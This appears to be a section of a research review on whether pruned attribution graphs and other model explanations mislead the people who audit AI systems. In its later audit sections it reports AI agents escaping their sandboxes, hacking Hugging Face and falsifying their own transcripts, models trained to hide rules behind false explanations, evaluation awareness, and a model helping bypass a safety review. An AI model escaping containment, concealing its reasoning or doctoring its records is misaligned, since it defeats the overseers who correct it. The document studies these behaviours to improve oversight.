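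*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In this study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists thought aloud as they used SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and then answered ten questions about the model.

The novices relied on SHAP for almost everything. They studied each plot closely, returned to it before answering, and treated its scores as the truth about the model. One recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, and thought an individual case fitted this pattern. In fact, women were far more likely to survive, as another novice correctly read from the plots.

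The experts began with their own hypotheses about the data, skimmed the plots and often wrote code to check them. This kept them from accepting SHAP's output uncritically, but it led to other mistakes. Many stopped looking once they had a first impression. Several noticed signs of a problem in the data or the model but blamed SHAP, and only two correctly distinguished such problems from faults in SHAP.

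The novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and the experts 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. Both groups were highly confident, at about 6 out of 7. Every participant was between 21 and 30 years old, and the researchers separated experts from novices mainly by a test score, so the experts were not especially senior.

So expertise seems to affect which mistakes people make more than how many they make. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams include both experts and novices and have them write down their interpretations separately before comparing them. They did not test this, but writing separately would at least keep a confident expert from talking a novice out of a correct observation.

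The researchers' recruitment also raises doubt about online studies. They first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited through more trusted channels. The 2024 experiment recruited partly through social media and did not interview its participants, so some of them may not have been practitioners either.

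Confidence did not reliably predict accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be slightly less accurate (−0.25). The results probably differ partly because the survey asked what a plot showed, such as which input ranked third, while the experiment asked about the data and the model. Someone can read a plot correctly and confidently but still be wrong about the model. Differences between the tools probably also contributed, since the 2024 group without tools was less confident and more accurate.

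### From single cases to a general picture

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but an overseer has to judge how the model behaves in general. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people generalize from explanations of single cases. Their participants were mostly laypeople. A moderator guided 40 of them by video call, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own.

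The researchers looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the applicant would miss a payment. Red shading marked the details that raised the estimate, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's estimated risk by 7 percentage points from the starting value of 32%.

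The researchers set a threshold for the display, leaving out effects smaller than one percentage point. Because the model used seven inputs, the hidden effects could together shift any one estimate by less than 7 percentage points. The study did not test whether hiding them affected anyone's understanding.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They looked for patterns in the colors, compared pairs of applicants and changed details to see what happened. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently, then loaded more examples and found one that contradicted this. Others remembered simple rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another detail, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that an effect must steadily rise or fall, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

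At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Moderated participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better. When tested on predicting the model's output, they got 2.66 of 8 questions right and the moderated participants got 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had therefore learned something, but less than their ratings of their own understanding implied.

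Writing an explanation lowered the moderated participants' self-ratings but had no significant effect on those of the crowd workers, who spent less time on it. Taking the test didn't lower ratings significantly in either group. The crowd workers' ratings fell only when they saw their results, and ended up lower than before they had seen any explanations. An overseer may never get such feedback, since nobody has an answer key for a model's hidden behavior.

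Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that took the test without seeing explanations. A poor result on any hard test might lower people's confidence, so the drop in confidence alone doesn't prove that the explanations had created an illusion of understanding.

### Rankings that hide rare cases

Practitioners often summarize a model by averaging its explanations of individual cases. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on rankings made this way. These rankings usually sort inputs by the average size of their effects across all cases, ignoring whether each effect is positive or negative.

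Suppose a model has processed 100 cases. Input A changes every prediction by 0.3, so its average effect is 0.3. Input B changes two predictions by 10 and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is 0.2. A ranking by average effect puts A first, although B has a far larger effect on those two cases. If they were the dangerous ones, the ranking would mislead an overseer. Averaging influence scores over many attribution graphs would create the same problem.

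The researchers compared this ranking with three others. The first uses the range between an input's highest and lowest effects, the second uses that range without the top and bottom 5% of cases, and the third counts how often the input is among the three strongest for a case. Only the full range would rank B above A. The trimmed range would give B a score of zero, so a statistic designed to resist outliers can exclude the rare effects an auditor is looking for.

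The census data showed the same pattern. Losses from investments ranked eighth by average effect but second by range, because they strongly affected the predictions for a few people. Gains from investments ranked third by average effect, yet they were among the three strongest inputs for only 20% of people.

Seven of the developers then examined a model, first with the usual ranking alone and later with all four. Five looked for places where the rankings disagreed and treated these as leads. After checking the additional rankings, one developer found a group of patients with impossibly low blood pressure, which was probably a data error. Several became less sure that they understood the model. One said that the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust.

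Okeson and colleagues did not measure whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate, although losing confidence in an oversimplified picture is an improvement. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of their doubts may have come from looking at the model a second time. The developers had remained confident with the first notebook even though its other plots contained much of the same information, so they needed a display that drew their attention to it. Even then, some doubted they would have time to compare four rankings at work.

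### Researchers who read attribution graphs

People who work with attribution graphs usually know far more about the method than the data scientists in these studies knew about SHAP. They also depend heavily on their own judgment. According to *ADAG*, in all earlier circuit tracing, researchers interpreted features ad hoc by looking at examples of text that activated those features.

As of December 2026, no interview study, survey or observation of people using attribution graphs appears to have been published. The closest is a set of interviews planned by computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston. Their *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invites researchers to discuss their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that includes attribution graphs. The sheet contains no findings.

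The most direct evidence so far comes from researchers' accounts of their own mistakes. The Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs mislabeled several features involved in simple addition. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was easy to mistake for a feature for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 comes next in the text examples for both.

The researchers could correct this error because the set of addition problems was small enough for them to plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of these, while a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 should be active on only 200. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features for rough sums of different precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but those numbers were just common in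 the examples.

The researchers found that even imperfect labels let them see much of a graph's structure. But one of the two addition features detects the input numbers, while the other represents the answer. A reader who confused them would think the model had already found the last digit at a step where it was still combining its inputs. Nobody can list every possible harmful request the way they can list every two-digit sum, and the researchers expected to make worse mistakes with the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusals.

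## Evidence on judgments about model safety

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied how heavily an explanation graph was pruned and measured whether people then judged the model safe. A good experiment would use a model with a known fault, so that researchers could score each verdict as right or wrong. The closest studies each lack part of this design. In one, people decided whether to deploy a model, but the explanations were written rules and the researchers deliberately omitted some information. Others were closer to a real audit, but language models did the judging.

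The studies below mostly concern how readers interpret an omission and whether other tests catch the mistake, which are the last two of the four conditions for pruning to mislead an overseer. They offer little evidence about how often pruning removes a dangerous effect.

### Law students and a biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether leaving something out of an explanation changes people's willingness to use a model. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should ignore. The clearest choices were to ignore race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

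The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted a model to use. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, assigned at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
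|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Present | Absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Present | Present | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved facts | Absent | Present | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases, so differences in how well they matched can't explain the result. The reasons students gave also mostly concerned race and gender. When an explanation showed both, adding the approved facts did almost nothing to persuade students.

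Each group had only about ten students, and 9.1% corresponds to one student in 11. Chance is still unlikely to explain the jump from about 10% to 70%, but one or two students could account for the further rise to 88%.

The researchers told the students in advance that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those who saw no mention of race or gender were willing to deploy the model. A caption saying that a graph is incomplete might work better than this warning because it would address the omission directly, but the experiment didn't test one.

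Lakkaraju and Bastani left race and gender out of the explanation because they knew the students would object to them, whereas a pruning rule ranks effects by strength alone. This model's rules began by dividing defendants by race, so pruning by influence would probably have kept race in the explanation. The study is therefore good evidence of how readers respond to an omission, but it is not evidence that pruning tends to remove the features readers would object to.

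Software could still leave out something objectionable by accident. An explanation can predict a model's decisions well without mentioning race if other facts about a defendant carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two inputs always have the same value and the model uses the forbidden one. An explanation that names only the permitted input will match every prediction, so selecting explanations for their accuracy does not favor the one that names the forbidden input. Attribution graphs are less prone to this problem because they trace activity inside the model, although they can also be unfaithful.

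### How many features an auditor needs

A short display might be enough if the strongest few features contain what the auditor needs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, examined this in a small alignment audit, a check for unwanted tendencies picked up in training. They trained two language models on online comments, but included toxic comments in only one model's data. The reader saw a text and the one to five most important features that a model used on it, and had to decide whether that model was trained on toxic comments.

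No people took part. Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, make the decisions in place of human readers.

They measured the value of each display in two ways. Its theoretic value is the gain in accuracy available to a perfect reader, who knows exactly how often each set of features goes with each kind of model. Its behavioral value is the gain an actual reader achieves. For example, suppose a reader without any display is right half the time. If a perfect reader would be right 80% of the time with the display, its theoretic value is 30 percentage points. If an actual reader is right 54% of the time with it, its behavioral value is 4 points.

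The theoretic value rose until the display had three features and then leveled off. At that point, the features alone offered about 96% of everything a perfect reader could gain from the available information. The simulated reader's accuracy followed a different pattern:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 points | −1 to 7 |
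| 3 | 2 points | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 points | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 points | 3 to 5 |

The theoretical result supports short displays. If three features contain nearly all the information relevant to the decision, a fourth and fifth add almost none, but they take time to read and their labels could be wrong. Yet the simulated reader kept improving with features that added almost no new information. Perhaps the extra features made an existing pattern easier to notice. Guo and colleagues conclude that their reader failed to extract much of the information in the display, and suggest training as one remedy.

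Three features are unlikely to be enough in general. The two models differed in what they had learned from their whole training data, so the difference could easily show up among the strongest features. The feature for a behavior that depends on a rare condition might rank fortieth on an ordinary prompt. The perfect reader has also learned from labeled examples what each feature indicates, an advantage no overseer has.

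The best length for Qwen3-14B, the simulated reader, is a poor guide to the best length for a person. Pruning adds no information to a graph, so a perfect reader would never do better with the pruned version. Any benefit comes from the reader's limits, and people have different limits from a language model. People get tired, lose their place and settle for the first plausible explanation, while a language model can read hundreds of labels in seconds.

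It is also unclear how much of the simulated reader's gain came from the content of the features. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. An experiment on pruning would need a similar comparison, with some readers seeing randomly chosen nodes.

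### Audits with planted behavior

A more demanding test compares how much auditors discover about a model with and without an interpretability tool. Researchers often do this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a quirk that it conceals, such as a secret or a hidden objective, and auditors try to uncover it. The auditor is often an AI agent.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports that interpretability tools clearly helped in earlier games of this kind. Those results are the best evidence that looking inside a model can improve an audit. But researchers plant the quirks through narrow extra training, and the results can vary a lot with how they do this training. It's also uncertain whether a tool that finds a planted quirk would find behavior that a model picked up by itself.

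Another difficulty is that the auditor might have uncovered the quirk just by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a hidden rule. Each model received ten facts about a case and answered yes or no. In one scenario, the question was whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

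A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, and a third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on unrelated facts. The rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and tried to predict that model's answers to 90 other cases.

When the models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the most useful tools were gradient-based ones, which measure how much the answer would shift if each fact changed slightly and which improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Circuit tracing, the technique that produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

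To explain this result, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores. They found that the gradient scores mostly reflected which facts decided the answer, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what their values were. A graph could therefore prominently show that logging is off without making clear whether the answer depended on it. Restoring pruned nodes would not fix this and might add more features with the same problem.

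The researchers also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the case, the earlier answers and the model's own explanation. If I is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), even a perfect auditor gains at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking, I and the gain are both zero. Pruning a graph can reduce I but can't increase it.

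The test may have somewhat understated how well circuit tracing works. It used imitation networks for Gemma that other researchers had trained before these rules existed, so the networks may have lacked features for the planted behavior. The model was also small, and the auditor was a fixed sequence of two language models, one to infer the rule and one to apply it. A person might have read the graphs better or worse. Zhong and colleagues reply that a tool that struggles with simple rules is unlikely to work in a real audit, which is harder. However, a real auditor can choose what to ask, while this one had to work from ten random cases.

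### Audits of behavior nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behavior that no one had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising responses and investigate the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The model got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

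The researchers then used these experiments as an exam. A second AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it altered how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. Some agents could also use one of three tools:

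- a list of the 15 strongest features at each chosen word
- a description of the model's activity in ordinary language
- a second model trained to answer questions about that activity

Agents given any one of the tools did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This was true with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it remained true after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

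The agents used the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it corrected their predictions. The tools usually identified both the concept that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but not the connection between them. When the edit did change the behavior, the ordinary-language descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

An attribution graph is meant to supply that connection, since its edges represent effects. None of the three tools was a graph, so this result isn't direct evidence against graphs, and it suggests a reason to use them. But in *Pando*, the edges didn't reliably help the agent.

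Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read the model's activity, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activity could have run the experiment and seen the answer. Real overseers can often run such experiments. A full investigation with 5 to 15 edited prompts cost only about $1 to $2, so testing a model directly is a practical way to catch mistakes that a graph leads people to make. But this works only for causes that someone thinks to test, and a reader can't get the idea from a node that has been pruned from the graph.

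### What a highlighted feature establishes

In workplace monitoring, a misread explanation can harm the person it concerns. Some employers use software to detect insider threats, such as workers who copy confidential files before leaving. The software learns what activity is normal and flags unusual days for an analyst to review. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) examined language models that do this and explanations that name the features most active on days of misuse.

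Angdembay distinguishes three levels of evidence for such an explanation. A feature is associated with misuse if it is more active on days of misuse than on other days. The model depends on the feature if changing the feature changes the model's predictions. The explanation is supported only if this dependence is specific to misuse and still holds under the comparisons and assumptions the researcher declared for it.

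The main detector's explanation passed the second level and failed the third. Removing the five named features made the model worse at predicting workers' behavior on days of misuse, so the model depended on them. But a comparison with five other features suggested that it depended on the named features even more on matched normal days. The detector used these features to predict ordinary behavior too, so an analyst who saw only the result for days of misuse might wrongly conclude that it had recognized signs of misuse.

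The association was also fragile. In one dataset, the chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 misuse days not used to choose them, and those 14 days came from two workers. Comparing each worker's days with that worker's own record instead of other people's replaced many of the features in the explanation.

Even a well-designed removal test depends on its control, a change that resembles the removal but leaves the named features intact. Researchers choose the control using a measure of resemblance, and there are two standard measures. Angdembay shifted the measure in the most damaging direction, by at most 18% of the distance between the two standards. In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, this either removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size changed the effect much less, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the weakness. Analysts'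 choices affect the tests of an explanation as well as the graph.

The same levels apply to a node labeled "this is a test" in an attribution graph. Its activity on a test prompt shows an association. If ablating it changes the answer, the model depends on it for that prompt. Supporting the claim that the model behaves well because it detects a test also requires a larger effect on test prompts than on similar ordinary ones. A missing node is much weaker evidence than any of these, because it shows only that the feature's measured influence on one prompt was low or that the tool never found the feature.

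Angdembay did not study analysts, and most of the workplace data were simulated. No one has tested whether analysts would make fairer decisions if explanations reported these levels.

### How laboratories use interpretability now

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models and toward narrower safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes this change at Anthropic. The team previously aimed to break models into understandable components and show how these interact, and that work produced attribution graphs. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

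One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less from reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on understanding the model's internal reasoning when it acted.

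Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, report results that fit this view, since a tool of this kind was among the three that didn't help.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for practical problems on which it can measure progress. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, DeepMind's Neel Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, so the study concerns the kind of feature an auditor might miss in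 a pruned graph.

Some important safety investigations seem not to have used interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not send prompts to the main model involved. Henry (2026) points out in a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that the words "activation," "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report. A word search is weak evidence about what OpenAI did internally, but METR's published account evidently relies on material other than interpretability results.

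### Whether overseers rely on one graph

These practices suggest an objection to concerns about pruning, since an overseer seldom decides anything from one graph. If a graph omits something dangerous, another source may reveal it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also discusses how evidence from inside a model can work together with tests of its behavior.

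The bail study offers some direct support. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore several explanations of the biased model. Only one of the six would trust it, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw a single explanation without race or gender. With so few students, one changed answer could have doubled that figure. The students could also ask how the model treated defendants of different races, and they already knew that race was a concern. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for would gain less from exploring explanations this way. The data scientists who used interactive dashboards also did no better than those with fixed plots.

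Extra evidence also helps less when the sources tend to fail together. Suppose a graph fails to reveal 30% of problems and a behavioral test fails to reveal 20%. If the failures are independent, the two together will miss 6% of problems (0.3 × 0.2). If the test misses only problems that the graph also misses, the two together will miss 20%, the same as the test alone.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. A model that recognizes an evaluation may behave well throughout, and an auditor who graphs one of the evaluation's prompts will be studying that same good behavior. The disguised request for malware, whose graph was mostly error nodes, was also the sort of prompt people write to get past other safeguards.

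The other evidence can be unreliable too. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Interpretability is therefore most valuable when a model's words and actions are hard to trust, but an overseer then also has the least evidence to check a graph against.

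A graph can also influence which other evidence an overseer collects. An auditor who sees a node for "harmful request" may test how the model handles differently worded requests. If the node for "this is a test" has been pruned, the auditor may never think to compare the model's answers with and without signs that it is being evaluated. The auditor could then run a dozen tests, all based on the same incomplete graph. No study has measured how often this happens, but many of the expert data scientists who used SHAP stopped looking once they formed a first impression.

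The objection is therefore strongest for decisions about releasing a model. These draw on many kinds of tests, so one pruned graph is unlikely to settle them. The objection is weaker for a narrow question within the review, such as whether the model recognizes when it is being evaluated, because a graph may be the main evidence. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. An auditor could reduce this risk by choosing the behavioral tests before looking at the graph.
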